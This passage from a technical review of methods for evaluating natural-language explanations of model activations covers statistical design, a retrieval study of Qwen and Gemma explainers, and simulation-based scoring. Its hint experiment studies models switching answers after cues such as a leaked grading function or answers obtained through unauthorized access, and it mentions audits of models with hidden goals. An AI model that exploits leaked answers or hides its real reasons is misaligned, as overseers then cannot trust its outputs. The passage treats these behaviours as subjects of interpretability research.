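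For a reader with 80% accuracy, the total variance of a single reading is 0.16. Suppose 0.08 comes from differences between documents, 0.05 from differences between explanations of the same document, and 0.03 from repeated readings. With 100 documents and one reading each, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. A tester who can afford 400 readings could use them in several ways:

| Use of 400 readings | Standard error |
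|---|---|
| 100 documents, one explanation each, four readings of each explanation | 3.7 points |
| 100 documents, four explanations each, one reading of each explanation | 3.2 points |
| 400 documents, one explanation each, one reading of each explanation | 2.0 points |

New documents help most because they reduce all three sources of variance. If documents are scarce, new explanations are better than repeated readings.

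Extra explanations may matter more when comparing methods, because testing both on the same documents cancels much of the variation between documents. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the remaining variation in such comparisons usually comes mostly from randomness in the models' answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowered it to 2–4 points. These results are about answers to benchmark questions, so a pilot would have to test whether explanations behave the same way.

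Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero removes most of this randomness but doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. Miller gives an example that also applies to lineups of two candidates. Suppose the reader's probability of choosing correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across lineups. The variance between lineups is then 1/12, and the randomness of a single reading adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the reader always picks the candidate to which it assigns the higher probability, so every lineup scores 0 or 1. The variance is still 1/4, but averaging over readings can no longer reduce it. If the reader answers with a single token, Miller advises scoring the probability it assigns to the right answer, which leaves only the variance of 1/12 between lineups.

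Denamganaï used one explanation per activation and one vote per lineup, both at temperature zero. This makes the run easier to repeat, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary with other explanations of the same activations.

The choice of reader and the wording of its instructions also affect the score, and adding lineups doesn't reduce this error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% too small in two applications. The problem worsens with more data, because the confidence interval shrinks around the result for one particular reader and prompt. Using several readers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that correlated errors made a panel of nine language-model judges equivalent to about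 two independent votes. By the design-effect formula, a correlation of 0.44 between the judges is enough to produce this reduction.

### Many comparisons at once

A test with four readers and five levels of difficulty produces 20 results. If no explanation helped and the results were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Kotawala calculates that with 40 comparisons, the correction requires about 2.1 times as many items for the same power. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, then the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. For example, p-values of 0.012, 0.021 and 0.040 all pass Holm's method,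 but only the first passes Bonferroni's threshold of 0.017.

Either correction has to count every comparison the tester ran. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies its correction to all pairs of models so that users cannot correct for only the comparisons they want to report. Denamganaï reports each hint-test result without such a correction, so an isolated significant result among them is weak evidence.

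When there are more than two methods, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) suggests fitting one statistical model to all their results. This model estimates an average for each method and allows for differences between items or groups of items, so it accounts for both pairing and clustering. The tester still has to correct for the number of comparisons.

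Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as they are significant is also a form of multiple comparison. Some tests remain valid at every stopping point, but they need more data, about 2.15 times as much in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro.

### When a test finds no difference

In the example with 200 lineups and frequent disagreement, the second method was 5 points better, but the p-value was 0.068. This doesn't show that the methods are equal. The 95% interval for the difference is

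0.05 ± 1.96 × √((0.15 − 0.05²)/200),

or about −0.3 to 10.3 points. If the true difference were 5 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 45% of the time.

To show that two methods are about equally good, the tester has to decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. An equivalence test at the 5% level then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. If the margin is 5 points and the methods are truly equal but disagree on 15% of lineups, the test needs about 510 shared lineups for 80% power. That is slightly more than it takes to detect a 5-point difference.

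A related mistake is to conclude that two readers differ because one's result is significant and the other's isn't. With 96 conversations, Denamganaï found a significant gain for a language model reading paraphrased candidates but not for the embedding-based readers. The paper also states that the difference between the two kinds of reader was not significant.

A good check is to run the whole analysis on two sets of explanations from the same verbalizer. The sets don't really differ, so an analysis that keeps finding a difference is flawed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with two samples from the same language model, and also fixes its equivalence margins in advance.

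### What to decide and what to report

Before the run, the tester should decide:

- the main comparison, and the smallest difference that would matter
- the number of documents, of lineups per document and of explanations per source
- the reader, its instructions and its temperature
- how to borrow explanations for the floor
- which comparisons to correct for, and when to stop collecting data
- the equivalence margin, if the aim is to show that two methods are about equally good.

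The report should include:

- the number of documents as well as the number of lineups
- each score and its floor, with intervals that account for lineups from the same document
- for each pair of methods, the difference with its interval, and how many lineups only one of them got right
- every comparison the tester ran, including those that found nothing
- the result for every lineup, with a label for its document.

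Publishing the score on every test item lets anyone redo the analysis with a different statistical test or correction. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, publishes these scores for each of its 19 models, so others can recompute all its tables without running a model.

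## A complete test on two language models

Denamganaï ran a retrieval test that combines hard distractors, paraphrased candidates, a shuffled-evidence floor and several readers given the same lineups. It covers the NLAs released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The main experiment tests whether a reader can use an NLA's description to identify the conversation it came from, and to tell a true account of that conversation from a slightly false one. Another tests whether the description reveals that a hint caused the model's answer.

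### The conversations

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. Denamganaï ran each model on 100 of them and recorded the activation at the last token of the assistant's reply. Each NLA's verbalizer then generated one description of each activation. Some conversations were too short for Gemma or had no usable lineups, which left 96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma.

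The Qwen NLA may have been trained on some of these conversations. According to its model card (kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*), half of its training data came from WildChat, and it explains about 75% of the variance on that data. Any overlap would probably help the NLA, so it is unlikely to explain the weak results below.

### Writing the true accounts

The candidates are short accounts of a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read each conversation up to the token of the activation and wrote four accounts of one or two sentences each:

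- the topic
- the theme, meaning the kind of exchange, such as homework help or role-play
- what the user does
- what the assistant does.

The instructions allowed only what the conversation states or directly shows. The same model then checked each account against the conversation and rejected 66 of the 400. Of these, 30 were about the theme, and the model often rejected them for loose descriptions like "a playful exchange".

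An October 2026 draft of the study used the verbalizer's own description as the true account. Qwen's reconstructor compared the candidates with the activation and ranked this description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with one claim altered, it ranked the original first 60% of the time (chance is 50%). But NLA descriptions often contain false claims, so an altered copy isn't necessarily less true than the original. Having an outside model write the accounts from the conversation solves this problem, because anyone can check them against that conversation.

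### Making and filtering the rivals

The hard distractors, or rivals, are copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. In one conversation, the user is "creating a detailed and thrilling reality-shifting adventure", which becomes a time-traveling adventure in one of the rivals. Denamganaï wanted two lineups for each of the 334 remaining accounts, one with eight rivals that each had one claim changed and one with eight that each had two changed. The same Qwen model wrote the rivals and did most of the filtering.

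| Reason for rejecting a rival | Rivals rejected |
|---|---|
| It duplicates another candidate | 7,304 |
| The judge prefers it to the true account, or changes its choice when the order changes | 1,472 |
| It adds or removes nothing | 1,149 |
| It rewrites too much of the account | 1,001 |
| It isn't fluent | 961 |
| Its new words also occur in the conversation | 774 |

At first, the judge in the second row had to decide whether the conversation supported a rival. It rejected true accounts under strict instructions and accepted plainly false rivals, including the time-traveling one, under loose instructions. Denamganaï therefore showed the judge the true account and the rival together and asked which was correct where they differed.

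As described earlier, this judge strongly favors the first candidate, so a rival stayed in only if the judge chose the true account over it in both orders. This prevents the order from affecting which rivals stay in, but it also removes subtle rivals that are hard for the judge to reject.

Most of the rejected rivals were duplicates, probably because a short sentence about one aspect of a conversation has only a few claims to change. After three rounds of writing, 76 of the 668 lineups had no rivals and 367 had fewer than eight. Accounts of the assistant's actions were the hardest to vary and made up 35 of the 76 lineups without rivals. A lineup with one rival counts as much in a conversation's average as a lineup with eight, although it is a much noisier measurement.

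Denamganaï also ran every reader on a second version of the lineups, with the true account paraphrased and the rivals unchanged. A paraphrase qualified only if the Qwen judge rated it equivalent to the original and an entailment model classified each as following from the other. In this version, a reader can't succeed just by matching the original wording of the true account to the evidence.

### The readers

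The language-model reader was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which reasoned step by step and picked one candidate. An entailment model and the two NLAs' reconstructors read the same descriptions. For comparison, the language model and the entailment model also read the conversation itself.

Two other readers used the activation directly. The reconstructor turned each candidate into a vector and compared it with the activation. A linear probe, which Denamganaï trained on 700 other conversations, predicted a text embedding of the conversation from the activation.

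To check that the language model reader was using the description, Denamganaï added a made-up word, "zorblax", to both the description and the true account. The reader's lineup AUC rose to 0.976. This shows that the reader uses the description, but not that it would detect a subtle claim, because a rare word is easy to match.

The idea for the check came from a harder version in Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*. Sood planted a word in every description of a run where outside pressure had changed the model's answer, then asked a judge to tell these descriptions from the others. The judge could have scored perfectly by noticing the word, but missed it.

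### Identification and discrimination

The distractors were accounts of the same aspect of eight other conversations for identification, and the rivals for discrimination. The table gives the results for Qwen. An asterisk marks a gain that differs significantly from zero.

| Reader and evidence | Identification, lineup AUC | Discrimination, normalised gain | Discrimination with the true account paraphrased |
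|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, conversation | 0.970 | 99.7%* | 91.8%* |
| Entailment model, conversation | 0.772 | 62.9%* | not run |
| Language model, description | 0.857 | 12.0%* | 12.5%* |
| Entailment model, description | 0.526 | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, description | 0.786 | 17.8%* | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, description | 0.806 | 18.1%* | 7.3% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, activation | 0.799 | 17.7%* | 2.4% |
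| Linear probe, activation | 0.857 | 17.3%* | 4.9% |

Every reader of the description or activation except the entailment model identified the conversation well, with a lineup AUC of about 0.79–0.86. These lineups had nine candidates, so the language model's 0.857 means it picked the right account about 75% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

The floors in this part of the test are slightly too low. Given a borrowed conversation, the language model had a lineup AUC of 0.441, which corresponds to picking the right account less than 1% of the time, much less often than by guessing. The lineups probably often included the account of the borrowed conversation, which would have drawn the model to that distractor. With a floor of 0.5, the language model's identification gain from Qwen's descriptions would fall only from 73% to 71%, so the conclusion doesn't change.

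Discrimination was much harder. The language model's gain was only 12% with Qwen's descriptions. With Gemma's, it was 26% on the original accounts and 25% on the paraphrased ones. The descriptions therefore help to reject false accounts, but they leave out or obscure most of what separates these accounts from true ones.

The near-perfect scores with the conversation are partly due to the filtering. A judge reading the same conversation had already rejected every rival twice, which left few rivals that could mislead such a reader. The entailment model was not used in that filtering but still closed 63% of the distance when given the conversation. This is better evidence that the conversation contains what a reader needs.

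The reconstructors and the probe gained a little more than the language model on the original accounts, but their gains fell to 2–7% after paraphrasing. Some decline is normal, as the earlier drop from 81% to 60% with an exact embedding of the conversation showed. A decline in the same proportion would have left Qwen's reconstructor with a gain of about 13%, above the 95% interval for its actual gain on the paraphrased accounts (−7% to 11%). Denamganaï concludes that the reconstructor responds to the true account's wording and doesn't separate the account's claims from false ones. The interval doesn't rule out a small effect of the claims.

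The theme and the assistant's actions were the only aspects on which most readers without the conversation gained significantly. At most two did so on the topic or the user's actions. The activation came from the end of the assistant's reply, so it may retain less information about the user's request.

This makes it hard to tell whether the verbalizer left out the missing details or the activation never contained them. The linear probe also recovered few of them, much as Dingeto found that probes recover specific facts less accurately than the gist. But a probe that predicts one general-purpose embedding can easily miss details that a probe for a single question would find. The low gains therefore show how much a reader can learn from the description, but not how much detail the activation contains.

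### Testing for private codes

A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor could also explain the low gains. The reconstructor swap described earlier gave evidence of a code only in the Gemma pair, and even there the 12-point advantage of Gemma's own reconstructor became an 18-point deficit after paraphrasing.

The identification results are further evidence against a useful code in the Qwen pair. Qwen's reconstructor was 5 points worse than Gemma's at identifying conversations from Qwen's own descriptions, and 15 points worse when the true accounts were paraphrased. Only the 15-point difference was significant.

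Denamganaï also tested for codes by rewording 60 of the descriptions and measuring how far the reconstructed vector moved. On this scale, 0 means no movement and 1 means the vector moved as far away as the reconstruction from a different activation's description. The median was 0.021, although Denamganaï had predicted that rewording would do substantial damage. The reconstructor picked the right activation out of 40 in 91.7% of cases both before and after rewording. Shuffling the words moved the vector farther, with a median of 0.152.

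For 5% of the rewordings, the vector moved by more than 0.25, although the judge considered the meaning unchanged. The typical description therefore doesn't depend on its exact wording, but a few do, and a reader can't tell from the text which ones.

### Comparing NLAs with other methods

Denamganaï replaced the NLA descriptions with the output of two other methods to see whether the problem is specific to NLAs. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier activation, which produces a list of likely next tokens. The reader saw the top 30. The activation oracle, available only for Gemma, received the activation and the request "Describe this text."

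| Text given to the language model | Identification gain | Discrimination gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen NLA | 73% | 12% |
| Gemma NLA | 77% | 26% |
| Gemma activation oracle, block 32 | 60% | 19% |
| Gemma activation oracle, block 24 | 47% | 8% |
| Qwen logit lens | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma logit lens | 21% | 7% |

Both alternatives did worse than the NLA for the same model, but the comparison probably doesn't show them at their best. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a model and evaluating at the 50% point, which in Gemma is block 24 of 48. The oracle did better at block 32, where the NLA reads, than at block 24, even though it wasn't trained on block 32.

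The generic request may be a bigger handicap, because it wasn't one of the oracle's training questions. Denamganaï deliberately didn't ask about the candidates, because the verbalizer isn't given them either. The logit lens might have done better if a language model had summarised the token list first.

The methods also reported different things about the same activation. A language model split the outputs into short concepts and checked whether each also appeared in the other method's output. At block 32, 71% of the oracle's concepts were missing from the NLA's description, and 84% of the NLA's were missing from the oracle's answer. In the examples that Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the content of the conversation, while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply. This could help explain why the NLA descriptions are often little use for rejecting a rival about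 the content.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

In all of these lineups, the conversation contains the right answer. An NLA would be more useful if its descriptions revealed something that the conversation doesn't, such as why the model gave an answer. Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and WMDP benchmarks.

In one example, the correct answer is A, but without a hint the model chooses B. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours D, the model switches to D. In the control version, the same hint points to B, and the model still answers B. In both versions the model gives the letter named in the hint, so only the run without a hint, which no reader sees, shows whether the hint changed the answer.

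Denamganaï used four kinds of hint, which were the professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, a grading function containing the answer, and an answer obtained through unauthorized access. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, Qwen chose that option 15–35 percentage points more often than without the hint. The hint changed the answer in 194 prompts, each with a control, which made 388 lineups. In each lineup, the reader chose between two accounts, that the hint had caused the answer or that the model would have given it anyway.

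#### Removing the answer-knowledge shortcut

As described earlier, a reader who knew the right answers could do well on these lineups just by blaming the hint whenever it pointed to a wrong option. On MMLU, the control hints pointed to the correct option in 60 of 95 cases, so this rule would get all 95 of the changed answers and 60 of the controls right:

(95 + 60)/190 = 0.82.

On WMDP, the same rule would score (99 + 51)/198, or 0.76.

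To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored the readers only on the lineups where the hint pointed to a wrong option. These contained 194 changed answers and 83 controls, so the scoring gave the two groups equal weight. A reader following the rule above would now attribute every answer to the hint. It would get all the changed answers right and all the controls wrong, and score exactly 0.5.

A stricter version kept only the questions that the model got wrong without a hint. The changed answers and the controls then came from the same questions, so question difficulty couldn't distinguish them either.

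#### Results

The table gives the normalised gains for Qwen. The first column is a check, in which the reader only had to say which kind of hint the prompt contained.

| Reader and evidence | Kind of hint | Cause, all lineups | Cause, wrong hints only | Cause, model also wrong without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, prompt | 99% | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| Language model, description | −1% | −8% | 0% | 6% |
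| Entailment model, description | 2% | 3% | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, description | 0% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Reading the prompt was enough to identify the kind of hint, but the descriptions didn't help. None of Qwen's 465 descriptions or Gemma's 630 at this position mentioned a hint. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% on the question of cause for either model.

A few of these small gains were statistically significant, but so was a gain of −0.3% for the language model, which is a good reason to discount isolated results here.

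The shortcut doesn't seem to have mattered much in practice. Using it would have closed 57% of the distance to a perfect score on the full set, but the language model reading the prompt closed only 11%. Its larger gain on the wrong hints may come from predicting which hints the model would follow, which it can do without information about the activation.

The activation did contain relevant information. For Qwen, a linear probe trained to separate changed answers from controls had an AUC of 0.73 on MMLU and 0.72 on WMDP. For Gemma, the AUC was 0.87 on MMLU and 0.76 on WMDP. On the MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, the AUC was 0.84, though with a wide interval of 0.67–0.96.

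The Qwen figures are probably a little high, because Denamganaï tried nine positions and chose the best one on the same prompts. The probe may also be detecting uncertainty rather than the cause of the answer. The model may be less certain when a hint contradicts its own preference, which would be enough to separate the two groups. The probe therefore shows that a verbalizer had useful evidence to report, but not that the activation represents the hint as the cause.

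#### Related results

The position of the activation seems to matter a lot. At the last token of the hint, Qwen's descriptions did repeat the hint's content, but they did so whether or not the hint later changed the answer. Sood found a similar pattern with two released NLAs on survey questions. A simple classifier could tell from an NLA's description which answer the model had chosen, with an AUC of at least 0.98. The AUC for telling whether outside pressure had changed that answer was only 0.58–0.60, where chance is 0.5.

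Sood also tested whether training rewards the verbalizer for reporting this. Adding a true sentence about whether the pressure had changed the answer helped the reconstructor no more than adding the opposite sentence. If the information doesn't improve reconstruction, training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including it.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest another explanation, that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. In their hint test, scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but further training and their improved versions of the NLA made no difference. However, they described the activation at the misleading mark itself, before the model answered. At the last token of the hint, Denamganaï's probe had an AUC of only 0.61 on MMLU and 0.57 on WMDP, so much of the information may appear later. The two tests used different models and prompts,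 and running them at the same positions would help settle this.

The problem also occurs outside multiple-choice hints. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Access to NLA descriptions didn't improve its predictions. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

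### Limits of the study

One model family wrote the true accounts, the rivals and the paraphrases, and did most of the filtering. Qwen's NLA starts from the same pretrained model, so its wording may resemble that of the accounts in some ways. Gemma's NLA starts from a different model and showed the same contrast between identification and discrimination. Another model's accounts could still mention different facts, and its rivals could be more or less subtle.

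No people took part in the test. A language model can compare nine candidates thoroughly, but a person who knows the subject might notice that a description is implausible or find a vague one useful. The 12% and 26% gains apply to DeepSeek and could be higher or lower for people.

Each model had only one NLA, and Denamganaï tested one description per activation. The difference between 12% and 26% could therefore come from the language models, from how their NLAs were trained, or partly from chance. The study also didn't test larger released NLAs, such as the pairs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B in kitft's collection *NLA Models*.

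The main experiment also tests only the easiest and hardest kinds of distractors. Its identification lineups use accounts of unrelated conversations, and its discrimination lineups use versions of the same account with one or two claims changed. Adding distractors from other conversations on the same topic would show whether the descriptions stop helping as soon as the topic matches or only when the accounts are nearly identical.

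## Comparison with simulation-based scoring

Simulation-based scoring gives the reader both the explanation and an input, so the reader doesn't have to find the input, only predict what the model does with it. The prediction can be about one part of the model, such as how strongly a neuron responds to each word, or about the model's answer.

### Predicting what a neuron responds to

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring in 2023, together with their GPT-4 descriptions of neurons. It has three steps:

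1. Collect some texts on which the neuron takes its highest values, and some random ones.
2. Give a language model the description and a text, and have it predict the neuron's value at every token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real values. This is the simulation score.

Here is an invented example for a neuron with the description "days of the week":

| Token | The | bakery | reopens | on | Friday | morning |
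|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Predicted value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With x for the real values and y for the predicted ones, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 60 / √(50 × 83.3) = 0.93.

Only the pattern matters, so predicting 5 for "Friday" instead of 10 would give the same score.

A description can score high and still have large errors. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of Bills and colleagues' descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, placing them in the top 0.6%. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it, then checked whether the neuron responded to them. They also searched a large corpus for words that the neuron responded to and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

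Precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons responded to 64% of the words that fit their descriptions. Recall was 0.50, so the descriptions covered only half of the words the neurons responded to. One "days of the week" neuron responded in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions can score so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten texts, five with the neuron's highest values and five random ones. The error lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in a random text. If one text in a thousand contains it, the probability is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Random distractors have the same weakness in a retrieval test.

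They also tested whether the model uses these neurons as described. For instance, a model that completes "The year after 2023 is" should change its answer if a neuron for years is set to the value it had for a different year. They found no evidence of such effects. A simulation score therefore doesn't show that a neuron has any role in the model's answers.

### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scoring

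The research group EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier that should separate the texts on which a feature is active from all others. Its example is a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Simulation tends to miss that a description is too broad, because a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation with the feature's actual activations.

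*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) introduces several cheaper scores based on this idea. The table compares three of them with simulation. The costs are for 100 texts per feature, with the language model Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer in every row except the last. The Spearman correlations come from 800 descriptions.

| Method | Task | Cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation |
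|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's value at every token | $3,600 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are ones to which the feature responds | $676 | 0.75 |
| Detection | Judge whether the feature is active anywhere in the text | $588 | 0.44 |
| Embedding | Rank the texts by their similarity to the description | About $50 | 0.28 |

The simulation cost applies only if the scorer's probabilities for every token in its prompt are available. Otherwise, the scorer has to write out its predictions token by token, which raises the cost to $18,700.

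Embedding scoring is the method most similar to a retrieval test. An embedding model turns the description into a search query, and texts with and without the feature into vectors. The score is the probability that a random text with the feature is more similar to the query than a random text without it. Paulo and colleagues used a 400-million-parameter model and found that a 7-billion-parameter model didn't give significantly better scores.

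This score is equivalent to an average lineup AUC. With 100 active and 100 inactive texts, it compares 10,000 pairs. A tester would get the same number by building 100 lineups, each with one active text as the right candidate and all 100 inactive texts as distractors, and averaging their AUCs. Embedding scoring differs from an ordinary retrieval test, which has only one right candidate, because it counts any text with the feature as a right answer.

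Embedding scores correlate better with detection (0.71) than with simulation. This makes sense, since neither detection nor embedding requires finding the exact token. Individual features can get very different results:

- A description about conjunctions and logical operators had a simulation score of 0.73. The simulator correctly marked "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. But the embedding score was only 0.43, below the chance level of 0.5, because a sentence about costs doesn't resemble a description of grammar.
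- A description about verbs and prepositions of movement had an embedding score of 0.74 but a simulation score of 0.04. The embedding model found the right sentences, while the simulator marked the wrong words in them.

An embedding-based retrieval test would also miss differences in grammar and format. It would share the problem with randomly chosen wrong texts, too. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of texts, so random texts without the feature rarely contain the relevant word and can't show whether a feature responds to "stop" everywhere or only after "don't". Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the wrong texts from similar features, much like McCann's proposal.

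### Predicting the model's answer

For a rationale, simulation means predicting the model's answer. A simple version gives a reader the question and the rationale, and counts how often the reader predicts the answer correctly. But a rationale often contains the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) quote a rationale that a model wrote for a multiple-choice question about marathon runners. One of the options was "exhaustion", and the rationale was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted".

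The leakage-adjusted score accounts for leakage by sorting items into those that leak and those that don't. An item leaks if the reader can predict the answer from the rationale alone. Within each group, the rationale's benefit is how much it improves predictions for a reader who has the question. The final score is the unweighted average of the two groups' improvements.

Suppose 80 of 100 items leak. The rationale raises the reader's accuracy from 60% to 95% on these items and from 50% to 55% on the other 20. The overall improvement is 29 percentage points, but the adjusted score is (35 + 5)/2, or 20.

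A drawback is that the smaller group may be tiny. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in the other. At 97%, the remaining 3% of items determine half the score, so the score can be very noisy.

Another solution is to show the reader the original question, the model's answer and its explanation, and have them predict the model's answer to a related question. Repeating the original answer is then much less useful. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this test for language models under the name counterfactual simulatability.

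The new question can't be too different from the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from the 2023 paper in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

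### Explanations that models give of their own answers

Mayne and colleagues avoided such questions by using real records that differ in at most two details. For example, one model predicts whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for another patient, who differs only in age and cholesterol. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets, with five other models predicting their answers.

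Mayne and colleagues measure the normalised gain in accuracy, as in a retrieval test, but their baseline is the score with no explanation rather than the score with a borrowed explanation. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, which they summarise as explanations correcting up to a third of the predictors' errors. The average gain was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes.

A perfect score isn't achievable when a model answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

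Explanations can also make predictions worse. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. But when the men and women traded places, it had the car swerve into the men.

Another experiment replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This is the closest equivalent to borrowing an explanation in a retrieval test. The table shows the average gains for the top three models in each family.

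| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside models lack. The advantage is consistent but small. Explanations borrowed from a model that knew only the question and the answer produced about 88–95% of the gain. If these borrowed explanations served as the floor, the normalised gain would be just 3–6%. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore mostly conveys a sensible way to reach that answer, which isn't specific to that model.

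### Comparing formats of explanation

The form of an explanation can matter as much as its source. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared rationales with attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the output. They found these parts by altering the input and measuring how the output changed, then described them in words ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences").

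GPT-5-mini predicted how each of three models would answer the second question in 1,204 pairs, with or without an explanation of that model's answer to the first. Both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
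| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Rationale after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The fluent rewritten attributions helped much less than the plain sentence template, so sounding natural isn't what makes an explanation useful.

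The large gain from reasoning may partly be leakage. In one example, the second question is about when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the reasoning gives the answer away by including the fact that the passage doesn't mention such an office. A leakage check like Hase and colleagues' would show how common this is. Reasoning is also partly interchangeable between models, since Llama's reasoning added an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers.

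### CHIVE and prompt edits

The pairs in these studies come from fixed datasets. The CHIVE pipeline instead starts from surprising behaviour in realistic conversations. Karvonen and colleagues built it to produce test questions about why a model did something:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Another model looks through the answers for unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
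4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 answers, so the original names were misleading it.

Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept true claims only if the change was at least 50 points, and false claims only if it was at most 15. The false claims are somewhat like hard distractors, because the agent had considered each of those edits promising enough to try.

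Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tested, and every 95% interval included zero. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor gave the same overall result.

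The predictor did use the tools. In the randomNum case, Karvonen and colleagues report that the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the misleading names. But in other cases the tools missed the cause or suggested a wrong one, and much of the information in their outputs was already visible in the conversation.

The result doesn't show how much a better description could have helped, because nobody knows how predictable these edits are without running them. The behaviours were also fairly simple. The same kinds of tools did help in earlier tests on models with hidden words or goals, probably because the secret was in the activations but not in the conversation.

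Some researchers value these tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used such tools to find the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

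### Choosing a model's own summary

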